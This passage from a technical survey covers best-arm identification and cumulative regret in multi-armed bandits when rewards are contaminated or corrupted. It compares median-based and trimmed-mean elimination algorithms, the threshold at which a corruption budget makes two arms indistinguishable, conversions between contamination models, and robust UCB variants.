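Each arm therefore has an unavoidable bias U(a), the error that remains even with infinitely many samples. In the worst case the best arm a* looks worse than it is by U(a*), while another arm looks better than it is by U(a). The difference that survives is the effective gap,

Δ̃(a) = Δ(a) − U(a*) − U(a),

where Δ(a) is here the difference between the true medians. If an effective gap is zero or negative, the adversary can make the two arms look equally good, and no algorithm can guarantee to pick the right one with probability above 1/2.

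When all the effective gaps are positive, a familiar algorithm works almost unchanged. Successive elimination, a close relative of the active arm elimination that a burst of early corruption defeats, proceeds as follows once medians replace averages:

1. It pulls every arm a minimum number of times, because the bound on the median's random error fails for very small samples.
2. In each later round it samples every remaining arm again and computes the median of all that arm's samples so far.
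3. It works out α, the random error that these medians may still have. After r rounds, α is of order √(log(Kr/δ)/r).
4. It drops every arm whose median is more than 2α below the highest one, and stops when a single arm remains.

Step 4 makes no allowance for the bias. It doesn't need one, because the best arm's median is too low by at most U(a*) + α and a rival's is too high by at most U(a) + α. The best arm's median is therefore above the rival's by at least Δ̃(a) − 2α. Since Δ̃(a) is positive, the best arm never falls more than 2α behind, so the algorithm never drops it. The rival goes as soon as Δ̃(a) − 2α exceeds 2α, that is, once α is below a quarter of the effective gap. Because α shrinks like 1/√r, this takes about log(1/δ)/Δ̃(a)² rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm names the best arm after a total number of samples of order

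Σₐ [1/Δ̃(a)²] × log(K/(δ·Δ̃(a))),

plus the initial pulls, where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. Without contamination the count is the same, but with true gaps in place of effective ones.

Altschuler and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

Σₐ [1/Δ̃(a)²] × log(1/δ)

samples on some problems with these effective gaps. They start from a hard problem without contamination, in which the gaps are Δ̃(a). The same observations could have come from a contaminated problem with larger true gaps, where the adversary had pulled the arms' medians towards each other as far as it could. An algorithm that identifies the best arm in the contaminated problem would therefore also identify it in the clean one, so it needs at least as many samples as the clean problem does. The upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor, and it's an open question whether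 an algorithm can remove it.

The obstacle is that effective gaps don't add up. For ordinary gaps, if arm B is 0.1 worse than arm A and arm C is 0.1 worse than B, then C is 0.2 worse than A. Some of the fastest identification algorithms depend on this. They may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives, and they can keep the total loss small because it is the sum of the small losses from each round. Under contamination, each comparison includes the biases of both arms. The effective gap between A and C equals the effective gap between A and B, plus the one between B and C, plus 2U(B). An algorithm that moves from A to B to C can therefore lose an extra 2U(B), however small each step seems. Successive elimination avoids this because it keeps the best arm until it has eliminated every other arm.

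Someone who has chosen a treatment or a department may also want to know how good it is, for example whether a new draw from it will be at least 10 with probability 80%. Altschuler and colleagues derive such statements from the samples the algorithm has already taken, by estimating the spread m₂ as well as the median. Contamination also limits how accurately anyone can estimate m₂.

### What stronger adversaries gain

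These bounds hold for both the prescient adversary and an oblivious one, who fixes the false distributions in advance. Knowing every reward doesn't help because an adversary moves a median the most by putting all the false values on one side, which doesn't require seeing the data.

A malicious adversary can shift the median further, because it also influences which samples are corrupted. Out of 1,000 samples, it can replace 100 true values above the median with values below all the others. The median of the corrupted list is then at about the 40th percentile of the original samples, instead of the 44.4th. The bias becomes B·m₂·ε, which is less than twice as large as before. For the uniform arm at ε = 0.1, it rises from 0.111 to 0.2.

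*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) contains a similar result for the simpler problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. A test that works when an oblivious adversary contaminates a fraction 2ε of the samples also works when an adversary inspects the clean data and then adds a fraction ε of false points, so the stronger adversary gains at most about a factor of two in ε.

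A doubled bias can still be decisive when the gap between the arms is small. The table compares two uniform arms of width 2 at ε = 0.1. Its sample counts are relative to the same problem without contamination and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| True gap | Effective gap, oblivious or prescient | Samples needed | Effective gap, malicious | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.7 times as many | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |
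| 0.5 | 0.278 | 3.2 times as many | 0.1 | 25 times as many |
| 0.25 | 0.028 | 81 times as many | −0.15 | impossible |
| 0.2 | −0.022 | impossible | −0.2 | impossible |

Contamination matters little when the gap between arms is much larger than the combined bias. As the gap shrinks toward the combined bias, the number of samples needed rises steeply, and when the gap is smaller than the bias, extra data don't help.

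### Clicks, and a threshold at 1/11

The median is not useful when rewards are 0 or 1, because an ad that 60% of visitors click on and one that 90% click on both have a median reward of 1. The mean is the right target for clicks, and contamination can shift it by only a limited amount because all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In the two-arm example, arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5. Suppose every false reward from A is a 0 and every false reward from B is a 1. The observed means are then

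- arm A: 0.6 × (1 − ε)
- arm B: 0.5 × (1 − ε) + ε

and the observed gap is 0.1 − 1.1ε. At ε = 0.05 the means are 0.57 and 0.525, so arm A is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.045 and the learner needs about five times as many samples to detect it. At ε = 0.1 the means are 0.54 and 0.55. A learner that compares averages will now choose the worse arm, and will become more confident in it as the data accumulate.

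At ε = 1/11, or about 9.1%, both arms show a mean of 0.545, and above that the order flips. No algorithm can raise this threshold, because if B were the better arm, with a probability of 0.6 against A's 0.5, the adversary could feed zeros to B and ones to A and produce the same 0.545 for both. Below 1/11, the observed gap is always positive, so comparing averages works given enough samples. For 0/1 rewards with a gap of Δ, the same calculation gives a threshold of Δ/(1 + Δ), slightly below the gap itself.

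A malicious adversary can reverse the order of A and B with a smaller fraction, ε = 0.05, because it corrupts only the rewards that it wants to change. It therefore lowers A's mean by ε instead of 0.6ε and raises B's by ε instead of 0.5ε.

### The best mean when rewards have no fixed range

In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) keep the usual definition of the best arm as the one with the highest mean, and do not require a fixed range. They object that the mean and the median can differ considerably, and that the slope condition around the median rules out every discrete distribution, including that of clicks.

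Their alternative assumption is that true rewards are sub-Gaussian with a known parameter σ, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This excludes the department where 1% of staff earn 6 million. Rare true values then contribute little to the mean, so the learner can discard them without changing its estimate much. The algorithm uses a trimmed mean, which drops a share of the largest and smallest rewards and averages the rest.

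The unavoidable bias is now of order

U = σ·ε·√log(1/ε).

The expression has this form because the learner can't check whether the most extreme rewards have been lost or faked. The most extreme share ε of a bell curve begins at a distance of order σ·√log(1/ε) from the centre, so losing or faking that share changes the mean by about ε times this distance. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption alone, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order. Where the slope condition holds, the median's bias is smaller, of order ε/(1 − ε) times the spread.

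Mukherjee and colleagues assume that contamination comes from an oblivious adversary, that the learner knows an upper bound on ε below 1/2, and that the best arm remains separable, so that all effective gaps are positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, successive elimination with trimmed means then needs at most about

max{ (8K/ε²) × log(1/δ), Σₐ [1/Δ̃(a)²] × log(K/(δ·Δ̃(a))) }

samples, leaving out a constant in the sum. The sum is the same as for medians. The other term covers the samples that the learner needs before it can trim reliably, and oddly, it grows as contamination becomes rarer. With two arms it is 1,600 × log(1/δ) at ε = 0.1 and 160,000 × log(1/δ) at ε = 0.01. Since ε only has to be an upper bound, a learner facing very little contamination can plug in a larger value. It then needs fewer samples to start trimming but has to accept a larger bias.

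The bound on the estimator's error assumes that the learner trims a share ε/2 from each end. But if the adversary puts all its false values far out on the same side, about half of them remain after trimming and can shift the average by any amount. Trimming slightly more than ε from each end prevents this and changes only the constants in the bound.

At each step, Mukherjee and colleagues' second algorithm finds the arm that currently looks best and the rival whose confidence interval overlaps most with that arm's, then pulls whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap. Because effective gaps aren't additive, the algorithm also has to pull every arm at least √t times by round t, which it wouldn't need to do without contamination. As δ goes to zero, its average sample count is within a constant factor of the lower bound, as long as the 8K/ε² term isn't the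 larger one.

In their simulation with four bell-curve arms and ε = 0.1, elimination with medians needed slightly fewer samples than elimination with trimmed means. The theory predicts this, because the mean and median of a bell curve coincide and the median has the smaller bias. The overlap-based algorithm needed the fewest samples, both there and on two real datasets, one of ratings of captioned *New Yorker* cartoons and the other of measurements of how well chemical compounds inhibit certain proteins. But it used narrower confidence intervals than the proofs justify. With the proven intervals, elimination with trimmed means did better than the overlap-based algorithm.

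### Outlasting a fixed budget

Unlike a contamination fraction, a corruption budget C matters less as a learner keeps sampling. Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to an arm's confidence interval after n pulls, and this term shrinks towards zero. With C = 100, it is 0.1 after 1,000 pulls, 0.01 after 10,000 and 0.0001 after a million. The unavoidable bias is therefore zero in the limit, and the learner can eventually separate any two arms whose means differ.

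Finding the best arm again takes about C/Δ additional pulls. For C = 100 and a gap of 0.1, that is about 1,000 extra pulls, compared with a few hundred to overcome random noise. For a gap of 0.001, it is 100,000 extra pulls, but overcoming the noise already takes millions. A fixed budget therefore adds relatively little to the hardest identification problems, which a fixed contamination fraction makes impossible.

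The learner needs an upper bound on C. Without one, it can never safely stop, because an adversary with a large enough budget could have fabricated every sample so far.

### A budget and a fixed number of rounds

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) studies how to find the best arm when the number of rounds T is fixed and the learner doesn't know the total corruption C. In its example, a drug company compares ten vaccine designs and can afford only 1,000 tests. Some test subjects turn out not to meet the entry criteria, which corrupts their results, and the company can't run more tests to outweigh the corruption. The paper uses the adversary defined by Lykouris and colleagues, who must choose the corruption before the learner draws its arm.

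Their algorithm divides the run into phases of equal length. In each phase, it pulls the remaining arms uniformly at random. It then ranks them by their average rewards in that phase alone, keeps the best 1/u of them, and repeats this until one arm is left. With u = 2, it halves the number of arms each time, so K arms take about log₂K phases. A larger u means fewer and longer phases, which limits the damage corruption can do in any one phase but raises the risk of dropping the best arm by chance.

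Let M be the number of phases, which is log K to the base u, rounded up. Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen arm is worse than the best by at most

8CM/T,

except with a probability that falls exponentially in T. If the smallest gap is Δ, the algorithm therefore identifies the best arm whenever C/T is below Δ/(8M). Above that level it may choose a worse arm, but the loss grows only in proportion to the corruption per round.

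They also show that when C/T exceeds 2Δ, no algorithm can reliably succeed on every problem with gap Δ. The adversary can lower the best arm's mean by 2Δ throughout the run, which puts it Δ below the runner-up. The learner then sees the same thing it would see in an uncorrupted problem where the runner-up is the best arm, so it can't give the right answer in both cases.

For two arms with a gap of 0.1, these results imply that corruption below 0.0125 per round is harmless in a long enough run, and that corruption above 0.2 can prevent the learner from finding the better arm. The actual threshold in this example is 0.05 per round. Suppose the adversary changes a 1 from arm A to a 0 and a 0 from arm B to a 1 in the same 5% of rounds. Both arms then give a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. Since only the largest change in a round counts, this uses an average of 0.05 of the budget per round,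 or about 500 units over 10,000 rounds. The adversary could produce the same probabilities if B were the better arm, so the learner can only guess. If the learner picks arms at random, corruption shifts each arm's observed average by at most about C/T. The observed gap is then at least about 0.1 − 2C/T, which is positive when C/T is below 0.05.

Picking arms at random matters here for the same reason as in BARBAR. Sequential halving, the standard algorithm for a fixed number of rounds, also eliminates half the remaining arms in each phase, but it pulls them on a fixed schedule, so the adversary knows which rounds of the first phase will go to the best arm and can corrupt only those. Zhong and colleagues prove that this attack can make sequential halving fail at least half the time with slightly more than 2ΔT/(K·log₂K) units of corruption. For 64 arms, gaps of 0.1 and 100 million rounds, that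 is a little over 52,000 units, while the randomized version with u = 2 has a guarantee up to about 208,000, and its advantage grows in proportion to the number of arms. In simulations of this attack with 32 arms and 2,000 rounds, the randomized algorithm also found the best arm more often than sequential halving.

That comparison needs a long run because the proven bound on the error probability has large constants. Even in the two-arm example, the bound falls below 1% only after about 230,000 rounds. The level of corruption proven to defeat every algorithm is also 16M times the level that this algorithm is proven to tolerate. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the best achievable loss doesn't depend on the number of arms, which would remove the factor M.

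When T is fixed in advance, the total C matters only relative to the length of the run. In the two-arm example, a budget of 500 is enough to hide the better arm over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the same budget can shrink the observed gap of 0.1 by only 0.001.

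## How one model translates into the other, and where the translation fails

Setting C = εT turns a contamination fraction of 1% over 10,000 rounds into a corruption budget of 100, but a guarantee for one model doesn't always carry over to the other. Translating a fraction into a budget works fairly well as long as rewards have a known range. The reverse often fails, because a budget doesn't limit where the corruption falls and may not limit how many rewards it affects.

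### From a fraction to a budget

Under Huber contamination, the number of bad rounds is a sum of T independent coin tosses, with mean εT and standard deviation √(ε(1 − ε)T). For T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these are 100 and about 10. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far such a sum strays from its mean, turns this into a ceiling. In the form that Gupta and colleagues use, the number of bad rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

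εT + √(3εT × ln(2/δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the ceiling is about 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each bad round adds at most 1 unit of corruption, so the adversary stays within a budget of 140 in at least 99% of runs. A learner that needs C as an input can use 140. BARBAR doesn't need a ceiling, because its bound depends on the corruption that actually occurs. On longer runs, the margin above the average number of bad rounds is smaller relative to that average. Over a million rounds, the average is 10,000 and the margin is about 400.

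The two models count arms differently, but the difference matters little. The budget counts the largest change to any arm in each round, whereas Huber contamination may use a separate coin flip for each arm to decide whether its reward is contaminated. With ten arms and ε = 0.01, separate flips would contaminate at least one arm in nearly 10% of rounds. But the learner sees only one arm per round, so against an oblivious adversary, a single flip shared by all ten arms would give it exactly the same distribution of observations while contaminating only 1% of rounds. Seeing the learner's choice before picking a false reward doesn't help the adversary either, because it can prepare a false reward for every arm in advance without using more of the budget.

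Huber contamination spreads the bad rounds evenly by chance, a useful fact that the conversion ignores. The early burst that defeats active arm elimination takes about 88 flips in the first 294 rounds. At ε = 0.01, Huber contamination produces about three bad rounds in that time. Gupta and colleagues observe that corruption at a fixed random rate amounts to shifting each arm's mean by at most ε, so ordinary elimination, without layers or BARBAR's epochs, already achieves regret of order εT + Σₐ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithms.

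Ignoring the even spread does more harm when the learner has to identify the best arm. Setting C = εT = 100 adds a margin of C/n = 0.1 for an arm that has received 1,000 of 10,000 pulls, but random contamination shifts that arm's average by only about 0.01. In the two-arm example, the learner can detect the gap of 0.1 with the smaller margin but not with the larger one.

### False rewards of unlimited size

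The conversion fails if a false reward can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reading of 1,000,000 uses almost 1,000,000 units of budget, about a hundred times the largest possible regret over 10,000 rounds. A regret bound with an additive C then gives no useful guarantee. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) cites this problem as a reason to study unbounded random corruption separately. The known bounds for the budget model grow linearly with C, so they don't suit large corruptions.

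Counting the corrupted rounds instead of adding up the sizes of the corruptions would bring the budget back to about 100. But the usual algorithms for the budget model rely on averages, which a single huge reading can still ruin.

If the learner knows the range of uncorrupted rewards, it can make the conversion work again by clipping every reward to that range. When the range is 0 to 1, each corrupted reward then adds at most 1 unit to the total corruption. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but a learner that knows its standard deviation σ and the range of the arms' means can still clip. With probability at least 99%, 10,000 uncorrupted rewards all fall within 5.4σ of their means, so clipping to a window that extends 5.4σ beyond the range of the means on each side is unlikely to change any of them.

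If honest rewards span a range of width R, Huber contamination converts into a budget of about εTR, so a wider range gives a larger budget. In the salary survey, clipping makes the budget finite, but the learner still needs a robust estimator, such as the median, to exploit how close together most salaries are.

### From a budget to a fraction

The ratio C/T is only an average over the whole run. If each false reward uses a full unit, the corrupted share of the first n rounds can be as high as

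min(1, C/n).

With C = 100 and T = 10,000, the adversary can corrupt all of the first 100 rounds, half of the first 200 or 10% of the first 1,000. An adversary who knows when the learner will pull arm a can corrupt a share min(1, C/n(a)) of that arm's n(a) observations. If the learner pulls an arm only 150 times, the adversary can corrupt up to two thirds of those observations and so set their median to any value. An algorithm designed for 1% contamination on every arm has no guarantee in this case.

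Picking arms at random, as BARBAR does, prevents an adversary who must act before the arm is drawn from singling out one arm. However, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) points out that the adversary can still spend its whole corruption budget in a single epoch.

A learner that knows C can restore the guarantee by gathering more data. If its estimates tolerate a fraction ε₀ of corrupted rewards on each arm, C/ε₀ pulls of each arm are enough. When ε₀ is about the size of the gap Δ, this is about C/Δ pulls per arm, which wider confidence intervals also require. These pulls add about KC regret in total, even if the adversary sees the learner's choices.

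### Caps that apply throughout the run

Some models cap the fraction of corrupted steps throughout the run, so the adversary can't concentrate its corruption early. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) studies a contextual bandit with such a cap. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, the adversary chooses which steps to corrupt, but at most a fixed fraction of the steps in any prefix of the run may be corrupt. If that fraction is 0.01, the adversary can't corrupt anything before round 100.

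This cap still allows a burst late in the run. After 9,900 clean rounds, the adversary can corrupt the last 100 in a row. It can also corrupt every observation of an arm that the learner pulls only once in every 100 rounds, because those pulls make up 1% of each prefix.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* caps the running share of false rewards in each arm, which protects such arms. This condition is stricter than Huber contamination with the same ε, which corrupts each reward independently with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, the cap allows no false rewards among an arm's first 19 observations, but Huber contamination produces at least one with probability 62%. By the Chernoff bound, the false share of an arm under Huber contamination stays below 10% from about the 570th pull onward with probability at least 99%. A guarantee for a running share of 2ε therefore covers Huber contamination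 at rate ε, except during the first few hundred pulls of each arm.

### The size of changes and the number of changes

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 and 0 otherwise, and an adversary wants that probability to look like 0.51 in each of 10,000 rounds. The adversary must change an average of 100 zeros to ones, so the total corruption is C = 100 in expectation.

Under Huber contamination, the bad coins come up regardless of the reward. If the adversary always reports a 1, the observed mean is

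0.5 × (1 − ε) + ε = 0.5 + 0.5ε,

so it needs ε = 0.02. About 200 rounds are bad, but in about half of them the reward was already 1 and nothing changes. An adversary who sees the rewards first can leave the ones alone and alter only zeros. It then has to alter just 1% of the samples.

The factor of two is specific to a mean of 0.5. Raising an arm's mean from p to p + s requires ε = s/(1 − p) under Huber contamination, while the budget per round is s regardless of p. Raising a mean from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore requires ε = 0.5, because the reward would already have been 1 in nearly all the contaminated rounds. The same change requires a corruption budget of only 100 units over 10,000 rounds. Lowering the mean from 0.98 to 0.97 requires an ε of just over 0.01.

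When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the adversary can use the same 100 units to add 0.01 to every reward, which alters all 10,000 of them. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a small constant shift like this to prove a lower bound on regret. Its attack shrinks a gap of Δ in every round, at a total cost of

T × (Δ/2 − 1/(8√T)).

For Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is 487.5 units. Flipping fewer than 5% of the rewards would use the same total, but this attack corrupts every round. With a smaller budget, the attack corrupts only the initial rounds.

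Many small changes can move a median further than an average. Suppose uncorrupted rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The adversary can move the median from 0.5 to 0.5 + s by raising every reward between these values to 0.5 + s. This changes a share s of the rewards by s/2 on average, so it uses a budget of s²/2 per reward. A budget of 0.01 per reward can therefore move the median by √0.02, or about 0.14, but the average by at most 0.01. An adversary who could instead replace 1% of the samples with any values between 0 and 1 could move either by only about 0.01.

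So a learner that uses medians can't simply set ε = C/T. It can still get a weaker guarantee by separating large changes from small ones. If the average change is c, at most a fraction c/s of the rewards changed by more than s. The learner can treat these as contamination, and the remaining changes shift the median by at most s. For c = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the learner must allow for 10% contamination and an additional bias of 0.1. With the best choice of s, the total error is of order √c instead of c.

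### Why it matters who picks the locations

For the median of a single arm, an adversary who chooses which samples to corrupt causes less than twice as much bias as one who has to rely on chance. The difference can be far larger when some observations carry information that the others lack. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, demonstrate this for linear regression, where a learner predicts a response from a list of known features, or covariates. The true response is a weighted sum of the covariates plus random noise of size σ. The weights are unknown, and the noiseless predictions lie between −R and R. The learner wants its own predictions to be close to the noiseless ones, as measured by the average squared error over the dataset. (Chen and colleagues write η for the contamination fraction.)

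Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patient records, and only 100 of the patients took a drug. The drug changes a blood measurement by either +100 or −100 units. Patients who didn't take it show no change, and every record has noise of about 1 unit. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the responses replaces the results of all 100 patients who took the drug. The remaining 9,900 records contain no information about the drug's effect, so the learner can't tell whether it is +100 or −100. Any estimate is off by at least 100 in one of the two cases. This error affects 1% of the records, so the average squared error in that case is at least 0.01 × 100² = 100.

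This is the argument behind their Proposition 1.3. If an adversary can corrupt the responses of any fraction η of the records, no algorithm can guarantee an average squared error below order

ηR².

If the records are corrupted at random instead, about one of the 100 treated patients has a false result. The median of the 100 results is typically within about 0.13 units of the drug's true effect. Since only 1% of records depend on this median, the average squared error is about 0.00016.

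Chen and colleagues prove a general result for random locations, in which the covariates can be arbitrary. Given an upper bound on η below 1/2, their algorithm achieves an average squared error of order

η²σ² × log(1/η),

plus terms that vanish as the dataset grows. The range R appears only in the vanishing terms. No algorithm can do better than order η²σ², so with enough data the error depends on the noise level and not on the range of predictions.

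The algorithm alternates between fitting the weights by least squares and lowering the influence of records that fit badly. Without a restriction, it might discard all 100 treated patients because they look different from everyone else. Chen and colleagues therefore require the records to retain nearly a share 1 − η of the original variation in every direction, including rare ones. The uncorrupted records satisfy this requirement with high probability when corruption strikes at random, because it then removes about the same share of the variation in every direction. If the adversary chooses which records to corrupt, it can remove all the variation in a rare direction, and the uncorrupted records then fail the requirement.

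More familiar robust methods, such as minimizing the absolute error or the Huber loss, don't make full use of the random locations of the corruption. Both losses are convex, and Chen and colleagues construct a case in which minimizing any convex loss leaves a squared error of at least order η³Rσ, even with unlimited data. These methods give too little weight to large errors on rare records.

Corrupting records at random locations also doesn't protect the learner if the adversary can change the covariates. At η = 0.01, the adversary controls about 100 of the 10,000 records, nearly all from untreated patients. It can relabel these patients as treated and report the opposite effect. The data then contain about as many treated patients with +100 as with −100, and the learner again can't tell which are real. Proposition 1.4 gives the same lower bound, of order ηR², for this adversary.

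Earlier results on regression with corrupt covariates avoid this problem by assuming that the covariates are spread fairly evenly, for example in a bell curve, so that no important direction depends on a small share of the records. In an online bandit, the learner knows which arm it pulled, so false covariates aren't a concern. But a rarely pulled arm resembles the rare treatment if the adversary can choose which rewards to corrupt. With an offline dataset, the adversary may be able to change the recorded states and actions as well as the rewards.

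### Strong contamination is a budget

Under strong contamination, an adversary can replace any εN of N samples, so it has a budget of εN replacements. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can change them by at most εN in total. Strong contamination therefore resembles a corruption budget more than it resembles Huber contamination, even though its limit is stated as a fraction.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts strong contamination to a reinforcement learner that gathers its own data. At each step, the adversary sees the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state, and may replace the reward and the next state with anything. Its only limit is that it may corrupt at most εK of the K episodes (K here counts episodes, not arms). It can use this whole allowance in the first εK episodes, just as an adversary with a total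 corruption budget can use all of it early.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their model with earlier work in which C/T goes to zero as the run gets longer. One earlier regret bound, of order C√T, is meaningless once C reaches √T, which in a run of a million episodes is 1,000 corrupted episodes, or 0.1%. This limitation comes from the bound, since the definition of a budget allows C to be any share of T.

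A guarantee for the budget model applies to strong contamination only if it covers an adversary who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward. This adversary uses its budget only on rewards that the learner observes, so playing arms at random no longer reduces the share of the corruption that reaches the learner.

The two ways of counting are not interchangeable. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) counts only changes to the selected arm, as Di and Gu do, but notes that one method for handling an unknown budget requires summing, over rounds, the largest change to any available arm. With K separate arms, strong contamination of the rewards can force regret of order KεT, which brings back the factor K that Tsallis-INF removes. Under Huber contamination with rewards between 0 and 1, εT would be enough.

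### From regret to suboptimality and back

Guarantees for online regret also say something about the quality of a final recommendation. Suppose a learner plays T rounds, picks one of them at random and recommends the arm it played in that round. The expected suboptimality of the recommendation is the average gap over all rounds, which is the regret divided by T. A regret of order √(KT) + KC therefore becomes a suboptimality of order

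√(K/T) + KC/T = √(K/T) + Kε,

with ε = C/T. For ten arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two terms are about 0.003 and 0.01. If C stays fixed on longer runs, both terms go to zero. If C grows in proportion to T, more data reduce only √(K/T). For Tsallis-INF, whose corruption term is C instead of KC, the second term is ε, or 0.001 in this example.

This calculation requires regret to be measured on the true rewards. Regret measured on the corrupted rewards can differ from it by up to 2C, which can increase the suboptimality by up to 2ε.

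Some dependence on ε is unavoidable because no algorithm can guarantee regret below order C on the true rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for their model of reinforcement learning, where no algorithm can guarantee suboptimality below order ε even with unlimited data.

To identify the best arm exactly, the learner can recommend the arm it played most often. Each pull of another arm adds at least the smallest gap Δ to regret, so if regret is below ΔT/2, the best arm received more than half of the pulls. If the corruption term is KC and T is large, this holds when C/T is below about Δ/(2K), ignoring constants. For two arms and a gap of 0.1, this threshold is 0.025 per round, half the 0.05 at which a budgeted adversary can make the two arms indistinguishable.

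The reverse conversion is possible too. A learner with a good identification method can explore for n rounds and play the recommended arm for the rest of the run. Under Huber contamination with rewards between 0 and 1, the corrupted share during exploration is still about ε. Exploring evenly gives regret of at most order

n + T × (√(K/n) + ε),

and the best choice of n makes this about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + εT.

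A budgeted adversary would use its whole budget during the n exploration rounds, where it can shift the averages by about C/n instead of C/T. The regret from exploration and corruption is then about n + TC/n, which is at least of order √(CT). For C = 100 and T = 10,000, √(CT) is 1,000, whereas the best online algorithms have a corruption term of order 100. A learner facing a budgeted adversary has to keep checking its choice after exploration.

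The table lists the conversions, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Conversion | When it holds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination ε to a budget of about εT | honest rewards have a known range of width 1, with clipping if needed | an extra √(εT) for bad luck; an arm with n pulls gets a margin of εT/n instead of ε |
| Strong contamination of εN samples to a budget of εN | always if the budget counts samples; only with a known range of width 1 if it adds up changes | the guarantee must cover an adversary who sees the learner's choice, so KC replaces C for K separate arms |
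| Budget C to strong contamination with ε = C/N | rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner analyses all N samples together | none for 0/1 rewards; with small changes to many rewards, a median's error can be √(C/N) instead of C/N |
| Budget C to a running share ε on each arm | rewards are 0 or 1, and every arm has at least C/ε pulls | regret of about KC when ε is close to the gap |
| Budget C to Huber contamination | not in general, because the adversary chooses the locations | in regression with rare covariates, squared error can rise from about ε²σ² to εR² |
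| Huber contamination ε to a running share of 2ε on each arm | after a few hundred pulls at ε = 0.05 | twice the share, and no guarantee for early pulls |
| Regret to suboptimality | regret is on the true rewards, and the learner gathered the data itself | regret divided by T, so KC becomes Kε |
| Suboptimality to regret, by exploring first | the share ε also holds during exploration | about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + εT; under a budget, √(CT) replaces C |

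## Cumulative regret when a constant share of rewards is corrupted

Altschuler and colleagues set cumulative regret aside because they consider it "not a reasonable goal" when contamination can be arbitrary and unbounded. The problem is clearest when regret is calculated from the rewards that the learner observes. In the two-arm example, always playing arm A earns about 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. If corruption changes a single observed reward to 1,000,000, the learner's observed total is far above 6,000, and its regret is close to minus a million whichever arms it played.

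Niss and Tewari, in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, reject that definition for this reason and measure regret on the true rewards alone, as do Agrawal and colleagues. The size of a false reward then affects regret only if it leads the learner to pull a worse arm, and each such pull adds that arm's true gap to the regret. In the two-arm example, regret can't exceed 1,000 whatever the adversary reports.

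The objection is still partly right. An unbounded false reward can shift an arm's average by any amount, so the learner needs some information about the spread of true rewards to discount false ones. Altschuler and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking arms by their medians. Niss and Tewari assume that true rewards are sub-Gaussian with a known bound on σ, and Agrawal and colleagues assume a normal distribution with known variance.

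### Gaps too large to hide

Suppose Huber contamination at ε = 0.01 affects the two-arm example. The observed gap is then at least 0.1 − 1.1ε = 0.089 in every round. A learner that compares averages needs on the order of log T/0.089² pulls of arm B to rule it out. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,700 pulls and a regret of about 170. Converting the fraction into a total budget of C = εT = 10,000 allows much more regret, up to 10,000, because an adversary can use that budget to hide the gap completely for about 100,000 rounds. Under Huber contamination, regret stays logarithmic when the gap is too large for the contamination to hide, even though the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T.

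Averages work here only because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The standard UCB algorithm plays the arm with the highest index, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), an adversary can make UCB-type algorithms incur regret linear in T once total corruption exceeds the order of log T. A constant share ε of corrupted rewards passes that level early. At ε = 0.01, a run of 10,000 rounds has about 100 false rewards, while log T is about 9.

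Niss and Tewari keep UCB's structure but replace the average with one of two robust estimates, the trimmed mean or the shorth mean. The trimmed mean here drops a share α of the rewards from each end. The shorth mean averages the rewards in the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of them. With 100 rewards and α = 0.1, the trimmed mean uses 80 and the shorth mean uses 90. The shorth mean may do better when the false rewards are moderate and all lie on one side, because it can cut more from that side than from the other.

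Their algorithm, crUCB, plays the arm with the highest value of

robust estimate + σ₀/(1 − 2α) × √(4 log t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm and σ₀ is the known bound on σ. With high probability, the trimmed mean's error is at most this bonus plus a bias term of 4ασ₀√(6 log t)/(1 − 2α). The index leaves out the bias term because it is the same for every arm and so can't change their order.

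The guarantee requires a small enough contamination fraction. With Δ as the smallest gap and trimmed means as the estimate, it requires

ε ≤ α ≤ Δ / [4(Δ + 4σ₀√(6 log T))].

Regret on the true rewards is then at most

8σ₀√(KT log T) + 15 Σₐ Δ(a),

which is the usual order for UCB without contamination. The proof also limits each worse arm to about 64σ₀² log T/Δ(a)² pulls, so regret is logarithmic when the gaps are fixed.

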